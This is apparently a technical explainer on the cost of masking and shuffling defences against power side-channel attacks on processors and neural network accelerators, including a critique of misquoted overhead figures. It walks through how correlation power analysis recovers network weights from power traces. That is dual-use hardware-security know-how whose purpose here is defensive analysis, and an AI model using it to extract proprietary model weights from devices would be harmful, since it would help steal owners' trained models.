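# The cost of masking against power side-channel attacks on CPUs and neural network accelerators

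## Masking, shuffling and the ways their cost is stated

A power side-channel attack recovers secret data from a chip by measuring how much electricity the chip draws while it computes. Switching a wire from 0 to 1 takes energy, and the number of wires that switch depends on the data, so the supply current varies slightly with the numbers being processed. Researchers first used this effect in the 1990s to extract cryptographic keys from smart cards. In *CSI Neural Network* (2018), Batina, Bhasin and colleagues used it to recover the number of layers and neurons in a neural network, its activation functions, and its weights, which are the numbers a network learns in training.

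Designers mostly defend against power side-channel attacks with masking or shuffling. Masking splits each secret value into random shares and computes only on the shares. Shuffling keeps the values unchanged but runs the operations in a new random order each time. Both require extra time, chip area, energy and random numbers. Published overheads range from under 1% to 141 times, and much of that range comes from differences in how people measured and stated them.

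### How an attacker recovers one weight

Neural network weights are worth stealing because they are expensive to produce. Training takes curated data, computing power and expertise, as *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) points out, and companies now ship the trained models inside cameras, drones and cars that customers can open. *BLACKJACK* (Ganesan, Fishkin and colleagues, 2023) adds two motives for theft. A model trained on patient records can reveal something about the patients, and a thief who has a bank's fraud detector can learn to get past it.

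*Hardware-Software Co-design for Side-Channel Protected Neural Network Inference*, by Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues, assumes the usual setting. The owner trains the network in a secure environment and loads the weights into protected memory on a device. The attacker has physical access to the device and knows the network's architecture and inputs, but cannot read the memory. The attacker can collect traces, each a recording of the device's power draw or electromagnetic emission during one run.

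To recover weights from power traces, an attacker needs a rule that predicts power from data. On a microcontroller, the memory bus uses the most power, according to Ganesan and colleagues. The chip resets all the bus lines to 0 before each read and then charges the lines that carry a 1, so the power rises with the number of ones in the value. This number is called the value's Hamming weight. For example, 21 is 10101 in binary, so its Hamming weight is 3. In hardware that overwrites a register, the Hamming distance, which is the number of bits that flip between the old value and the new one, is often a better predictor.

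Correlation power analysis (CPA) then tests guesses against the recordings. Suppose the chip multiplies a known input x by a secret weight, and suppose the weight is really 3. The attacker runs the device with four different inputs and notes the power at the moment of the multiplication. For each candidate weight the attacker computes the products, takes their Hamming weights as predictions, and asks how well the predictions track the readings. The readings here are invented, in arbitrary units:

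| Input x | Power reading | Prediction if the weight is 1 | Prediction if it is 3 | Prediction if it is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 9.2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 6.9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Correlation with the readings | | 0.36 | 0.997 | −0.06 |

The last row is the Pearson correlation coefficient. With h for the predictions, t for the readings and a bar for a mean, it is

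ρ = Σ(h − h̄)(t − t̄) / √[ Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(t − t̄)² ]

The attacker picks the candidate with the largest absolute correlation, which here is 3. But a weight of 6 would have scored the same, because doubling a binary number shifts its bits without changing the number of ones. Real attacks have this problem too. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) warn that the correlation for the first weight may not be robust, and they recommend guessing the first two weights together. Once the chip adds the second product to the first, the attacker can tell the two candidates apart.

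A network computes each neuron as a running sum, s₁ = w₁x₁, then s₂ = s₁ + w₂x₂, and so on. Once the attacker knows w₁, they can predict s₂ for every candidate w₂, and can recover the rest of the neuron's weights, then the rest of the layer's, in the same way. They can then use the recovered weights to compute the inputs to the next layer. An eight-bit weight has 256 candidates, and a 16-bit floating-point weight has about 35,000 in the range where trained weights usually lie. The attacker can reuse the same traces for every weight. Ganesan and colleagues recovered every weight of a small network (32, 10 and 5 neurons in its three layers) from an ARM M0+ microcontroller with 100 traces.

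### How far the attack reaches on current hardware

Unlike a microcontroller, which does one thing at a time, an accelerator runs many operations in parallel, and each adds noise to the power measurements of the others. In *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026) derived equations for how the correlation falls as more multiply-and-accumulate units run at once, and checked them on an FPGA, a chip whose logic the user can rewire. More parallelism makes the attack harder but does not prevent it. In *A Full-Stack Approach for Side-Channel Secure ML Hardware*, Dubey and Aysu attacked a fully parallel binarized neural network (BNN), whose weights and activations take only two values, on an FPGA and needed 40,000 to 45,000 traces for a confident guess.

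*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023; conference version at USENIX Security 2025) then extracted weights from the graphics processors of two Nvidia Jetson boards, small computers for cameras and robots. The attack needed up to 20 million traces, and ten days of recording on the older board. Kraken later attacked the Tensor Cores, the matrix units that modern networks mainly use, and recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network on a Jetson Orin Nano. The paper gives two figures for the average number of traces needed, 300,000 and 100,000, in neighbouring sentences. The attackers also chose the inputs, setting three of every four to zero so that only one weight mattered at a time. In work they call exploratory, the same team detected data-dependent emissions from a desktop RTX 4090 card a metre away, through glass.

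Qaiss and colleagues know of no attack that has recovered every layer of a realistic trained network from an edge device, and their simulations suggest why. With noise-free readings, an attacker could recover an AES key from fewer than ten traces, but 150,000 were too few to recover every weight of an eight-layer image classifier exactly. Rounding in floating-point sums makes neighbouring candidate weights indistinguishable, and the data varies less and less in deeper layers. An attacker may need only a copy that works as well as the original, which took 5,000 traces for the eight-layer network, 20,000 for one with 11 layers and more than 200,000 for one with 21. At a realistic noise level, the first layer alone took more than ten million traces.

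The threat varies widely between devices. The overheads people quote are mostly for protected microcontroller-class processors and small BNN accelerators, whose unprotected versions can be broken with between a hundred and tens of thousands of traces. A high overhead is easier to justify on these devices than on a chip where noise and depth already protect against attack.

### Masking, its order, and shuffling

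CPA works because the attacker can predict an intermediate value from a known input and a guess. Masking prevents this by randomizing the intermediate values. In the earlier example, the input is 7 and the weight is 3, with arithmetic modulo 256. Before computing, the chip draws a random number, such as 200, and replaces the input with two shares, 200 and 7 − 200 = 63 (mod 256). It multiplies each share by 3, which gives 88 and 189. These add up to 277, which is 21 modulo 256, the correct product. If the random number on the next run is 10, the shares are 10 and 253, the products are 30 and 247, and the sum is again 21. The value 21 doesn't appear until the chip adds the shares, and an attacker who knows that the input was 7 still cannot predict the Hamming weight of either product.

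In arithmetic masking, the shares combine by addition modulo a fixed number. In Boolean masking, they combine by exclusive-or, bit by bit. For example, masking 7 (00000111) with 11001000 gives 11001111, and applying the mask again gives 7 back. Multiplying by a weight and adding are simple on arithmetic shares because the chip can treat each share separately. An activation function is harder and needs a gadget, which is a small masked circuit or routine built for that operation.

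In the example, the input is split into shares but the weight is not. Dubey and Aysu state that their masked summation works this way. They consider the unmasked weight vulnerable to template attacks, in which the attacker first learns what each value's power consumption looks like on a similar device, but not to the correlation attack they set out to stop. A comparison of two "masked" designs therefore needs to account for which values each one masks.

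The masking order is the number of intermediate values an attacker may combine without learning the secret. First-order masking, which needs at least two shares, protects against an attacker who looks at one value at a time. A one-bit secret shows where that protection stops. If the secret is 0, the two Boolean shares are (0,0) or (1,1) with equal chance; if it is 1, they are (0,1) or (1,0). Either share alone is a coin toss. But add the two Hamming weights together and a secret of 0 gives 0 or 2, while a secret of 1 always gives 1. The averages agree and the spread does not, so an attacker who measures the spread learns the bit. Such a second-order attack usually needs many more traces, since it compounds the noise of two readings. Three shares would stop it, at a higher cost again. (Kraken also describes a "higher-order" attack, but its target has no masking at all. There the term means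 pooling several readings that depend on one weight, to save traces.)

Shuffling belongs to a different family of defences, called hiding, which make the signal noisier or harder to align without splitting the data. A neuron with ten weights needs ten multiplications, and their order does not affect the sum, so the chip can pick a new random order on every run from 10! = 3,628,800 possibilities. A variant with less overhead randomizes only the starting point and then proceeds in sequence, which leaves ten possible orders. Either way, each multiplication still leaks as much as before, but the attacker no longer knows which weight produced the reading at a given moment, so averaging over many traces mixes the right readings with wrong ones.

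### What a leakage test establishes

Designers of masked hardware support their claims with proofs and measurements. In the probing model, the adversary may read a set number of wires inside the circuit, and the designer proves that the values on those wires are jointly independent of the secret. A stricter version also lets the adversary read every signal feeding those wires, back to the last register, because signals in a real circuit arrive at slightly different times and can briefly combine shares that should stay separate. These proofs quickly become infeasible for large designs, as Dubey and colleagues note, so teams prove the gadgets secure and then test the whole chip by measurement.

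The standard measurement is the test vector leakage assessment, TVLA for short. The tester records one group of traces with a fixed input and another with random inputs, and compares the two averages at every point in time with Welch's t-score:

t = (μ_fixed − μ_random) / √( σ²_fixed / N_fixed + σ²_random / N_random )

Here μ is the mean of a group, σ² its variance and N its number of traces. A score beyond ±4.5 counts as leakage.

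The score depends heavily on N, the number of traces in each group. If both groups have the same variance, t equals the difference between their means, in standard deviations, multiplied by √(N/2). For a device with a real leak of 0.01 standard deviations, the expected score is 1.6 with 50,000 traces per group, so the device passes. With 500,000 traces per group, the expected score for the same device is 5.0, so it fails.

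"Secure up to one million traces", the kind of claim that Dubey and colleagues make for their masked processor, means that the testers found no difference in averages larger than roughly 0.009 standard deviations, which is what a million traces can expose when split evenly between two groups. The result applies to their FPGA board, their probe and their choice of fixed input. It does not show that an attacker needs more than a million traces, because a better probe may get more from each trace. An attacker could also collect 20 million traces, as in BarraCUDA.

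The test also misses second-order leaks. In the one-bit example the averages were identical for both secrets, so a test on averages would find no leak however long it ran; the tester would have to compare the spreads. Dubey and colleagues claim only first-order security, which is the right claim for two shares. They ran both a leakage test and a correlation attack, though they write that a clean result on the first implies a clean result on the second. This is reasonable for an attack of the same order on traces of the same number and quality, but even then a fixed input that happens to draw average power can hide a leak.

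A failed test is limited evidence too, because the test flags any dependence on the data, whether or not an attacker can use it to recover a weight. It can also raise false alarms. By chance alone, a score passes ±4.5 about seven times in a million, and BarraCUDA's traces of a single layer ran to 400,000 points, so two or three false flags per test would be unsurprising. BarraCUDA therefore checked several flagged points by correlation.

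### Measuring the cost

The most common measure is the number of clock cycles that a computation takes. It is convenient because a simulator can count cycles exactly, but a user waits in seconds, and protective logic often lengthens the slowest path through a circuit and forces a lower clock rate. The two effects multiply:

time ratio = (protected cycles / baseline cycles) × (baseline clock / protected clock)

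The baseline is the unprotected design. If protection raises the cycle count from 2,000 to 3,000 and lowers the clock from 100 MHz to 80 MHz, running time increases by a factor of 1.5 × 1.25 = 1.875. The cycle count alone would give a factor of 1.5, because it omits the slower clock.

Masking can also affect latency, the time until one result is ready, much more than throughput, the number of results per second. Suppose masking lengthens a pipeline from 10 stages to 20. One result then takes twice as long, but a thousand results in a row take 1,019 cycles instead of 1,009, because the pipeline still delivers one per cycle once it is full. A paper could accurately report either twice the latency or a 1% slowdown for this design.

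Designers measure area in several units. On an FPGA, they count lookup tables (LUTs), which are small memories used in place of logic gates, and flip-flops, which store one bit each. On a manufactured chip, they count equivalent gates or square millimetres. Protection can raise the LUT and flip-flop counts by quite different factors, and neither count converts reliably into square millimetres. The baseline matters at least as much. Doubling a block that fills a tenth of a chip gives an area ratio of 2 for the block and 1.1 for the chip.

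Energy is average power multiplied by time, so a design that draws 10% more power and runs 1.5 times as long uses 1.65 times the energy, which is the figure that matters on a battery. Random bits are the easiest overhead to leave out of a paper. Masking a 784-pixel image with one fresh byte per pixel takes 6,272 random bits before the network computes anything, and the gadgets inside the network may need more. The chip needs a generator that can supply these bits fast enough, and the reported figures may not include the generator's area and power.

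"An overhead of 1.5x" can mean that the protected design takes 1.5 times as long as the baseline or that the extra time is 1.5 times the baseline, so a 100-millisecond run could become 150 or 250 milliseconds. The difference is trivial at 141x but large at 1.5x or 2x. Percentages normally state an increase, so an overhead of 100% is a ratio of 2. Papers often mix the two conventions. In one sentence, Ganesan and colleagues compare a "2×" latency overhead for a masked processor with 0.56% for their own shuffling hardware. The 0.56% is clearly an increase, a ratio of 1.0056, but the "2×" could mean a ratio of 2 or 3.

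That comparison comes from a short survey of masking in their paper, which gathers the figures that people commonly quote. As Ganesan and colleagues state them, they are:

| Protected design | Latency overhead | Area overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Masking applied to CPUs | 141× | none stated |
| RISC-V processor modified for masked inference | 2× | none stated |
| Masked neural network accelerators (two papers cited together) | up to 2.8× | up to 5.9× |
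| Masked accelerator by Maji and colleagues, fully connected layers only | 1.4× | 1.64× |

These figures use different baselines, so their order in the table does not rank the designs by cost. Some also do not match the papers they come from.

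## Where a masked design spends time, area and random bits

Operations that a chip can perform on each share separately need about twice the resources when masked, while other operations need many times more. The overhead of masking therefore depends on what the chip computes.

With Boolean masking, exclusive-or (XOR, written ⊕) is one of the cheap operations. If x = x₀ ⊕ x₁ and y = y₀ ⊕ y₁, then

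x ⊕ y = (x₀ ⊕ y₀) ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ y₁)

To XOR two masked values, the chip XORs their corresponding shares separately. With two shares per value, this takes two XOR gates instead of one, and no random bits. Operations that work share by share like this are linear. NOT needs only one inverter, because inverting one share inverts the secret.

AND, which is non-linear, accounts for most of the time, area and random bits that Boolean masking adds. Designers can build any digital circuit from AND, XOR and NOT, so the overhead of a masked AND largely determines the overhead of the whole masked circuit.

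### A masked AND gate by hand

Multiplying out the shares gives four products:

x·y = (x₀ ⊕ x₁)(y₀ ⊕ y₁) = x₀y₀ ⊕ x₀y₁ ⊕ x₁y₀ ⊕ x₁y₁

Each product is safe by itself because it contains only one share of each input, but combining the products can leak a secret. For example, x₀y₀ ⊕ x₀y₁ = x₀(y₀ ⊕ y₁) = x₀y, which depends on the secret y. The circuit therefore has to mix in a fresh random bit r before it combines the products.

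Groß (2018), in *Domain-Oriented Masking*, describes the classical gadget for this, which Trichina published in 2003. It starts from r and adds the products one at a time:

q₀ = (((r ⊕ x₀y₀) ⊕ x₀y₁) ⊕ x₁y₀) ⊕ x₁y₁
q₁ = r

Suppose x, y and r are all 1, with shares x₀ = 1, x₁ = 0, y₀ = 0 and y₁ = 1. Only the product x₀y₁ equals 1. The running value starts at 1, stays at 1 after the first product, drops to 0 after the second, and stays there. So q₀ = 0 and q₁ = 1, and their XOR is 1, the correct answer.

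A masked AND gate uses four AND gates, four XOR gates and one random bit in place of a single AND gate. *BoMaNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2020) counts three random bits for the same masked gate because it includes the two that split the inputs into shares.

### Glitches and registers

Trichina's gadget is secure only if r arrives first, which an ordinary circuit does not guarantee. If x₀y₀ and x₀y₁ reach the second XOR gate while the wire for r is still at 0, that gate's output briefly takes the wrong value x₀y, an error called a glitch. The output stays at 0 when y is 0, but when y is 1 it goes to 1 in the half of runs where x₀ is 1. The average power therefore depends on y, which a first-order attack can detect.

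Designers first tried to repair the gadget by balancing wire delays, which Groß says takes enormous effort late in the design process. The usual remedy is to add registers, which hold a value until the next clock tick and so impose an order on the signals. BoMaNet puts flip-flops in front of the XOR gates. The extended version of that work, *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues, 2021), reports a latency of four cycles for the resulting gate.

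They also tried leaving out the registers and packing the whole gate into one lookup table. This cut the complete design's LUTs by a factor of 2.7 and its flip-flops by a factor of 3, but a test on the adder detected leakage at about 270,000 traces. They suggest that such a gate could still be good enough for neural networks, since an attacker can extract similar networks with a few million ordinary queries and no power measurements. The gate failed the leakage test with about a tenth as many traces as that attack needs queries, although failing the test doesn't show that an attacker could recover the weights.

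Domain-oriented masking, which Groß developed with Mangard and Korak, needs fewer registers because it places them only where shares mix. It assigns share 0 of every variable to one domain and share 1 to another. Writing R for a register, the AND gate is

q₀ = x₀y₀ ⊕ R(x₀y₁ ⊕ r)
q₁ = x₁y₁ ⊕ R(x₁y₀ ⊕ r)

With the same numbers as before, the registers hold 1 ⊕ 1 = 0 and 0 ⊕ 1 = 1. Both x₀y₀ and x₁y₁ are 0, so the output shares are again 0 and 1. Before the register, a glitch can combine only x₀, y₁ and r, which include one share of each secret. After the register, the cross-domain product is already randomized and no longer changing.

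The gate requires x and y to have independent shares. If a circuit multiplies a value by itself using the same shares, x₀y₁ becomes x₀x₁, so a single product combines both shares of one secret. The designer then has to re-randomize one input, which takes random bits not included in the gate's count.

A threshold implementation protects against glitches by splitting the function into several parts and giving each part all the shares except one, so that no glitch inside a part can reveal the secret. The outputs of the parts must XOR to the right answer. They must also be uniformly distributed, which Groß describes as usually the hardest condition to meet. An AND gate needs three shares and three parts. The first part handles products without x₀ or y₀, the second those without x₁ or y₁, and the third those without x₂ or y₂. Together they cover all nine products. In general, the method needs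 dt + 1 shares for masking order d and a function of algebraic degree t. AND has degree 2, so it takes three shares at first order and five at second order, while domain-oriented masking takes two and three. The extra shares also require more computation for every linear operation and more storage for every value.

| First-order AND gate | Shares | AND gates | XOR gates | Registers | Fresh random bits | Cycles added |
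|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | none | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trichina, without registers (leaks through glitches) | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Domain-oriented | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Threshold implementation | 3 | 13 | 12 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Groß gives the gate counts for Trichina's gadget and the threshold implementation, and the domain-oriented counts follow from the equations above. He notes that a threshold version with two random bits would need fewer gates. The domain-oriented gate needs two more registers if it must accept new inputs every cycle.

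### How the cost grows with the masking order

Second-order masking uses three shares, so an AND gate has nine products:

q₀ = x₀y₀ ⊕ R(x₀y₁ ⊕ r₀) ⊕ R(x₀y₂ ⊕ r₁)
q₁ = R(x₁y₀ ⊕ r₀) ⊕ x₁y₁ ⊕ R(x₁y₂ ⊕ r₂)
q₂ = R(x₂y₀ ⊕ r₁) ⊕ R(x₂y₁ ⊕ r₂) ⊕ x₂y₂

At order d, the gate computes (d + 1)² products, of which d(d + 1) combine different domains and need a register. The two products that combine the same pair of domains use the same random bit, so the gate needs d(d + 1)/2 random bits.

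| Masking order | Shares | Gates for a masked XOR | Products in a masked AND | Registers | Random bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 12 | 6 |

Going from first-order to third-order masking doubles the size of an XOR gate, but it quadruples the products in an AND gate and multiplies its random bits by six. Groß notes that the number of traces an attacker needs grows exponentially with the order. The added security justifies the overhead in theory, but higher-order masking is easy to get wrong. BoMaNet stays at first order and cites research showing that straightforward extensions to higher orders had security flaws.

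Designers can also trade time, area and random bits against one another. Groß describes a variant that uses more registers but needs only about d(d + 1)/4 random bits. Another variant removes registers, which cuts the AES S-box (the cipher's non-linear step) from at least five cycles to one or two, but it needs more random bits and a larger circuit.

### A neuron under Boolean masking

BoMaNet is a masked binarized neural network that recognizes handwritten digits. It has 784 input pixels, three hidden layers of 1,010 neurons and ten outputs. Each weight is +1 or −1, so a neuron in the first layer adds or subtracts each of the 784 pixels, adds a constant, and keeps only the sign of the result. The unprotected version does one addition per cycle, and its activation function is a single NOT gate on the sign bit.

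Boolean masking makes the additions expensive because of the carries. To add bits a and b and an incoming carry c, the chip computes

sum = a ⊕ b ⊕ c
carry = ab ⊕ bc ⊕ ca

The sum bit is linear, but the carry takes three masked ANDs, and the next bit position depends on that carry. In the version with registers, each bit position takes five cycles, so a 20-bit addition takes 100 cycles in sequence and uses 60 masked ANDs and 60 fresh random bits.

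The delay is worse in a neuron, because each addition needs the result of the previous one. Each masked addition takes 100 cycles, plus one to store the sum, so 784 additions take 784 × 101 = 79,184 cycles. The unprotected adder needs about 784 cycles for the same work, so the slowdown is about 101-fold, not 784-fold as the BoMaNet paper states.

Dubey and colleagues avoid the wait by working on 101 neurons in rotation. While the first neuron's addition moves through the adder, the chip starts one for the second neuron, then the third, and by the time it returns to the first, that sum is ready. The adder again completes one addition per cycle. But the chip must store 101 unfinished sums, and the circuitry for this makes up about two thirds of the LUTs that masking adds to the design, compared with 12% for the masked adder itself.

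A faster adder needs less of this storage. The extended design uses a Kogge–Stone adder, which works out for each bit position whether it creates a carry (ab) and whether it would pass one along (a ⊕ b). It then merges neighbouring positions into larger and larger groups, so 20 bits take five rounds of merging instead of 20 steps in sequence. The latency falls from 100 cycles to about 30. Dubey and colleagues break down the area as follows:

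| Block | LUTs with the simple adder | LUTs with the Kogge–Stone adder |
|---|---|---|
| Masked adder | 929 | 1,572 |
| Random number generators | 1,188 | 3,112 |
| Storage and control for unfinished sums | 5,486 | 1,792 |

The second design also includes shuffling, which accounts for only 16 LUTs. The faster adder is bigger and needs so many more random bits that their generators take up twice as much logic as the adder itself. The design is still smaller overall because its storage shrinks to a third, so anyone comparing only the adders would have chosen the larger design.

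After the additions, the activation function requires almost no computation. The sum is already in Boolean shares, so the chip takes the two shares of the sign bit and inverts one of them. To choose the largest of the ten outputs, BoMaNet reuses the masked adder as a subtractor. It subtracts each score from the largest so far, and if the sign bit of the difference is 1, a masked multiplexer (a circuit that selects one of two inputs) selects the new score. A second masked multiplexer keeps track of which output has the largest score, so the classification stays in shares.

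### The same neuron under arithmetic masking

Addition is linear over arithmetic shares, so an ordinary adder can compute the whole weighted sum on each share. In *ModuloNET*, Dubey, Ahmad and colleagues (2022) report that a 15-bit Boolean masked adder uses 716 LUTs, 788 flip-flops and 45 random bits per cycle. Arithmetic masking replaces it with one extra plain adder, which takes 5 to 10 LUTs, and uses 15 random bits. *ModuloNET* masks the inputs but not the weights, as does the design by Dubey and Aysu.

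Neural networks normally use signed integers, and subtracting a random mask from a signed integer leaks information through the sign. For a pixel p and a random mask r, both between 0 and 255, p − r is negative for 248 of the 256 possible masks when p is 7, but for only five when p is 250. An attacker who can see the sign bit of the share therefore learns roughly how large the pixel is. Arithmetic modulo 256 avoids this leak because negative results wrap around, making every value from 0 to 255 equally likely.

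ModuloNET therefore runs the entire network in modular arithmetic. Its modulus K is a power of two, so the adder only has to drop any carry beyond its top bit. Negative sums wrap into the upper half of the range. With K = 2¹⁵ = 32,768, for example, −5 becomes 32,763, and the top bit still gives the sign. K has to be large enough that positive and negative sums do not overlap. On the handwritten digits, the error rate was 35.86% with K = 2¹³, 1.5% with 2¹⁴ and 1.23% with 2¹⁵. The modular network was less accurate than a standard BNN by 0.27 percentage points on the digits and 0.77 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

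The activation function, which was nearly free under Boolean masking, now becomes the expensive step. It needs the sign of the sum, and the top bits of the two shares do not determine it:

| Share 0 | Share 1 | Top bits of the shares | Sum modulo 32,768 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 12,763 | 1 and 0 | 32,763 | −5 |
| 20,000 | 12,773 | 1 and 0 | 5 | +5 |

The two cases differ only in whether the lower 14 bits produce a carry, which the chip has to compute without adding the shares directly. ModuloNET splits each bit of both arithmetic shares into Boolean shares and feeds them through a Kogge–Stone carry chain made of domain-oriented AND gates, keeping only the parts that affect the top bit. The chip uses this masked carry chain once per neuron instead of once per addition, and it doesn't delay the additions.

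The result is a one-bit activation in Boolean shares, but the next layer needs arithmetic shares. ModuloNET pads each one-bit share to 15 bits with 14 random bits and converts the pair with a circuit by Golić, which works up from the lowest bit through a chain of multiplexers. At the output layer, a similar circuit converts arithmetic shares back to Boolean ones, because scores are easier to compare bit by bit. Modular arithmetic also complicates the comparison, because it represents a score of −5 as 32,763, which would rank above every positive score. The chip therefore searches first for the largest score below K/2 and considers the rest only if it finds none.

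These extra steps use up part of the saving. ModuloNET needs 96 random bits per cycle in total, against BoMaNet's 73, even though its weighted sums need far fewer. The security proof for its conversion circuits is also weaker than the one for its activation function, because it ignores glitches. Dubey and colleagues say that designers could substitute glitch-resistant converters, but their figures do not include the overhead of doing so. Designers may have few such converters to choose from. Hutter and Rezaei Shahmirzadi, in *Efficient Boolean-to-Arithmetic Mask Conversion in Hardware*, describe hardware studies of this conversion as quite limited and mostly devoted to Boolean masked adders.

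Both designs also benefit from the simplicity of BNNs. Most networks use multi-bit activations, often with the ReLU function, which sets negative sums to zero and leaves the others unchanged. To mask ReLU, Dubey and colleagues propose converting the full sum to Boolean shares, then combining the inverted sign bit with every other bit through masked ANDs. A 15-bit sum needs 14 masked ANDs and 14 random bits per neuron, in addition to the conversion. Pooling layers, which keep the largest value in each small region of an image, need only an OR in a BNN but a full masked comparison in a network with 8-bit values. Overheads measured on BNNs are therefore probably too low for most other networks.

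### Paying in time or in area

Even when masking only duplicates an operation, the designer can process the shares one after the other on the same hardware or side by side on two copies. For a neuron with 784 inputs and arithmetic shares, and leaving out the activation function, the choices are:

| Design | Adders | Cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected, one adder | 1 | 784 |
| Masked, shares in turn | 1 | 1,568 |
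| Masked, shares side by side | 2 | 784 |
| Unprotected, two adders | 2 | 393 |

In the last row, one adder sums the even-numbered products, the other sums the odd-numbered ones, and a final cycle combines the two sums. The two masked designs have the same area-delay product and perform the same 1,568 additions, so the additions take about the same energy in both.

Processing shares in turn can leak the secret. If the second Boolean share overwrites the first in a register, the pattern of bit flips is x₀ ⊕ x₁, which equals the secret. To prevent this, the chip has to clear the register in between, which takes another cycle, or use a different register, which takes more area.

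The overhead of the masked design with two adders also depends on the baseline. It is as fast as the unprotected design with one adder but has twice the adders, and it takes 1.99 times as long as the unprotected design with two adders. The RISC-V coprocessor by Dubey and colleagues works this way, with two adders that handle one share each when a layer is masked and split the even and odd products when it is not.

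## Checking the cost of protected CPUs and the figure of 141 times

The figure of 141 times for masked CPUs is a misquotation. Ganesan and colleagues give it as the latency overhead of masking a processor, and they cite *Metis* (Antognazza, Barenghi and Pelosi, 2021). *Metis* describes a processor that protects itself mainly by code morphing, which replaces instructions at run time with randomly chosen equivalents. The paper reports that this processor cuts the execution time overhead "by 21× to 141×" compared with software that morphs its own code continuously. The figure of 141 is therefore the reduction in overhead relative to another defence in the best case, and a larger number would mean a lower overhead.

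### Code morphing in software

A correlation attack works best when the same value appears at the same point in every trace. Code morphing makes this less likely by computing each result in several different ways. For example, a processor can compute 6 XOR 3 in at least three ways, shown here with four-bit numbers:

| Version | Values computed, in order | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 6 XOR 3 | 5 | 1 |
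| (6 OR 3) − (6 AND 3) | 7, 2, 5 | 3 |
| (6 AND NOT 3) OR (3 AND NOT 6) | 12, 4, 9, 1, 5 | 5 |

If the processor picks a version at random on each run, the attacker doesn't know whether the 5 will appear after one, three or five instructions. But the 5 still appears unmasked on every run, so code morphing is a form of hiding, not masking.

Software that morphs itself is slow because it has to make a random choice before every sensitive instruction. Some early systems also compiled new code while the program ran. *The MEET Approach* (Agosta, Barenghi and colleagues, 2015) rejects run-time compilation as too slow for small embedded devices, and notes that it also needs program memory that the device can overwrite. The compiler in this later system prepares the alternatives in advance and replaces each sensitive instruction with a jump to code that picks one at random. The program no longer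 compiles code as it runs, but it still has to make the random choice and the jump.

Morphing also doesn't protect data moving to or from memory. A load puts the same value on the bus whatever instructions surround it, and much of a microcontroller's leakage comes from the bus. Agosta and colleagues therefore mask any sensitive value that the compiler has to move to memory when it runs short of registers. Metis combines morphing and masking in the same way, which may be why it was cited as a masked CPU.

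### How Metis morphs instructions in hardware

Metis is a modified version of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip with a small processor core called Ibex. Ibex uses RISC-V, an instruction set that anyone may implement and extend. A program turns on morphing by setting one bit in a status register and needs no other changes.

The alternatives sit in a dedicated memory as tiles, which are short sequences of ordinary RISC-V instructions. When the core fetches an instruction that has tiles, such as XOR, it stalls the pipeline and runs one of the tiles instead. Intermediate results go into separate morphing registers, so a tile cannot overwrite anything the program is using.

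The software marks some memory regions as masked. When the program loads from one of these regions, the core stalls and also loads the corresponding mask. It flushes the bus buffers before the transfer so that a masked value and its mask do not overwrite each other. On each load, the core also refreshes the mask with a set probability.

In a poster about the design, Antognazza and colleagues describe two sets of tiles, both covering XOR, AND and a left shift. The shuffling tiles offer two variants of each operation, made of the original instruction and up to three dummy operations. The morphing tiles offer eight variants, each with up to four dummy instructions.

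They then ran a correlation attack on AES-128, the standard cipher with a 128-bit key, which failed with 200,000 traces against the shuffling tiles and with a million against the morphing tiles. They report these results as improvements of more than 250 and more than 1,250 times over the unprotected processor, which implies that recovering the key from that processor took about 800 traces. The morphing tiles are not necessarily five times as strong, because neither attack succeeded and the ratios differ only because the team collected five times as many traces from the morphing tiles.

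Metis uses less than 8% more FPGA resources than the original OpenTitan, not counting its random number generator. The baseline is the whole chip, so the increase relative to the processor core alone would be larger.

### What Metis costs in time

Antognazza and colleagues timed Metis on ten standard block ciphers, including AES, Triple DES and Present. The poster gives an overhead of 1.05× for the shuffling tiles and 1.61× for the morphing tiles, when each load has a 25% chance of refreshing the mask. Raising that chance to 75% adds about 6%.

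The 1.05× cannot be a ratio of running times. The extra logic lowers the clock from 48 MHz to 40 MHz, which by itself makes every program take 1.2 times as long. The figures could have three other meanings:

| Meaning of 1.05× and 1.61× | Time ratio, shuffling tiles | Time ratio, morphing tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of clock cycles | 1.26 | 1.93 |
| Increase in running time, slower clock included | 2.05 | 2.61 |
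| Increase in clock cycles | 2.46 | 3.13 |

The poster's captions do not settle the matter. One describes the execution-time overheads as "taking into account" the different clock rates, which could mean that the designers included the slowdown or that they corrected for it. A separate plot shows the overhead in wall-clock time, which would be redundant if the first plot already included the clock. But a 5% rise in cycles seems too small, and 105% is easier to believe, because block ciphers constantly use XOR, AND and shifts. Metis adds up to three dummy operations to each of these, as well as extra loads for the masks.

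Whichever meaning is right, Metis takes about 1.3 to 3.1 times as long as the unprotected chip, far less than 141 times. The morphing software it replaces probably took tens or hundreds of times as long as unprotected code on some ciphers, because otherwise Metis could hardly reduce the software's overhead by a factor of 141. That slowdown would still come from morphing in software, not from masking a CPU.

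Hardware can also hide operations without replacing them. *Mitigating Power Attacks through Fine-Grained Instruction Reordering* (2021) describes PARADISE, a processor that changes the order in which instructions run. Its performance, measured in instructions per cycle, fell by an average of 3.7% on a subset of SPEC CPU2017, a set of general computing benchmarks, and by 2.6% on smaller test programs. This measure would not include any drop in clock speed. As with Metis's dummy operations, the data stays unmasked.

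### A processor that masks every value

*Design and Implementation of a Secure RISC-V Microprocessor* (Stangherlin and Sachdev, 2022) provides the best-documented case for the cost of a CPU that really is masked. It describes a chip manufactured in a 65-nanometre process that contains three versions of the same small processor, all generated from the same source design. One has no protection, one uses Boolean masking throughout, and one combines masking with precharge logic.

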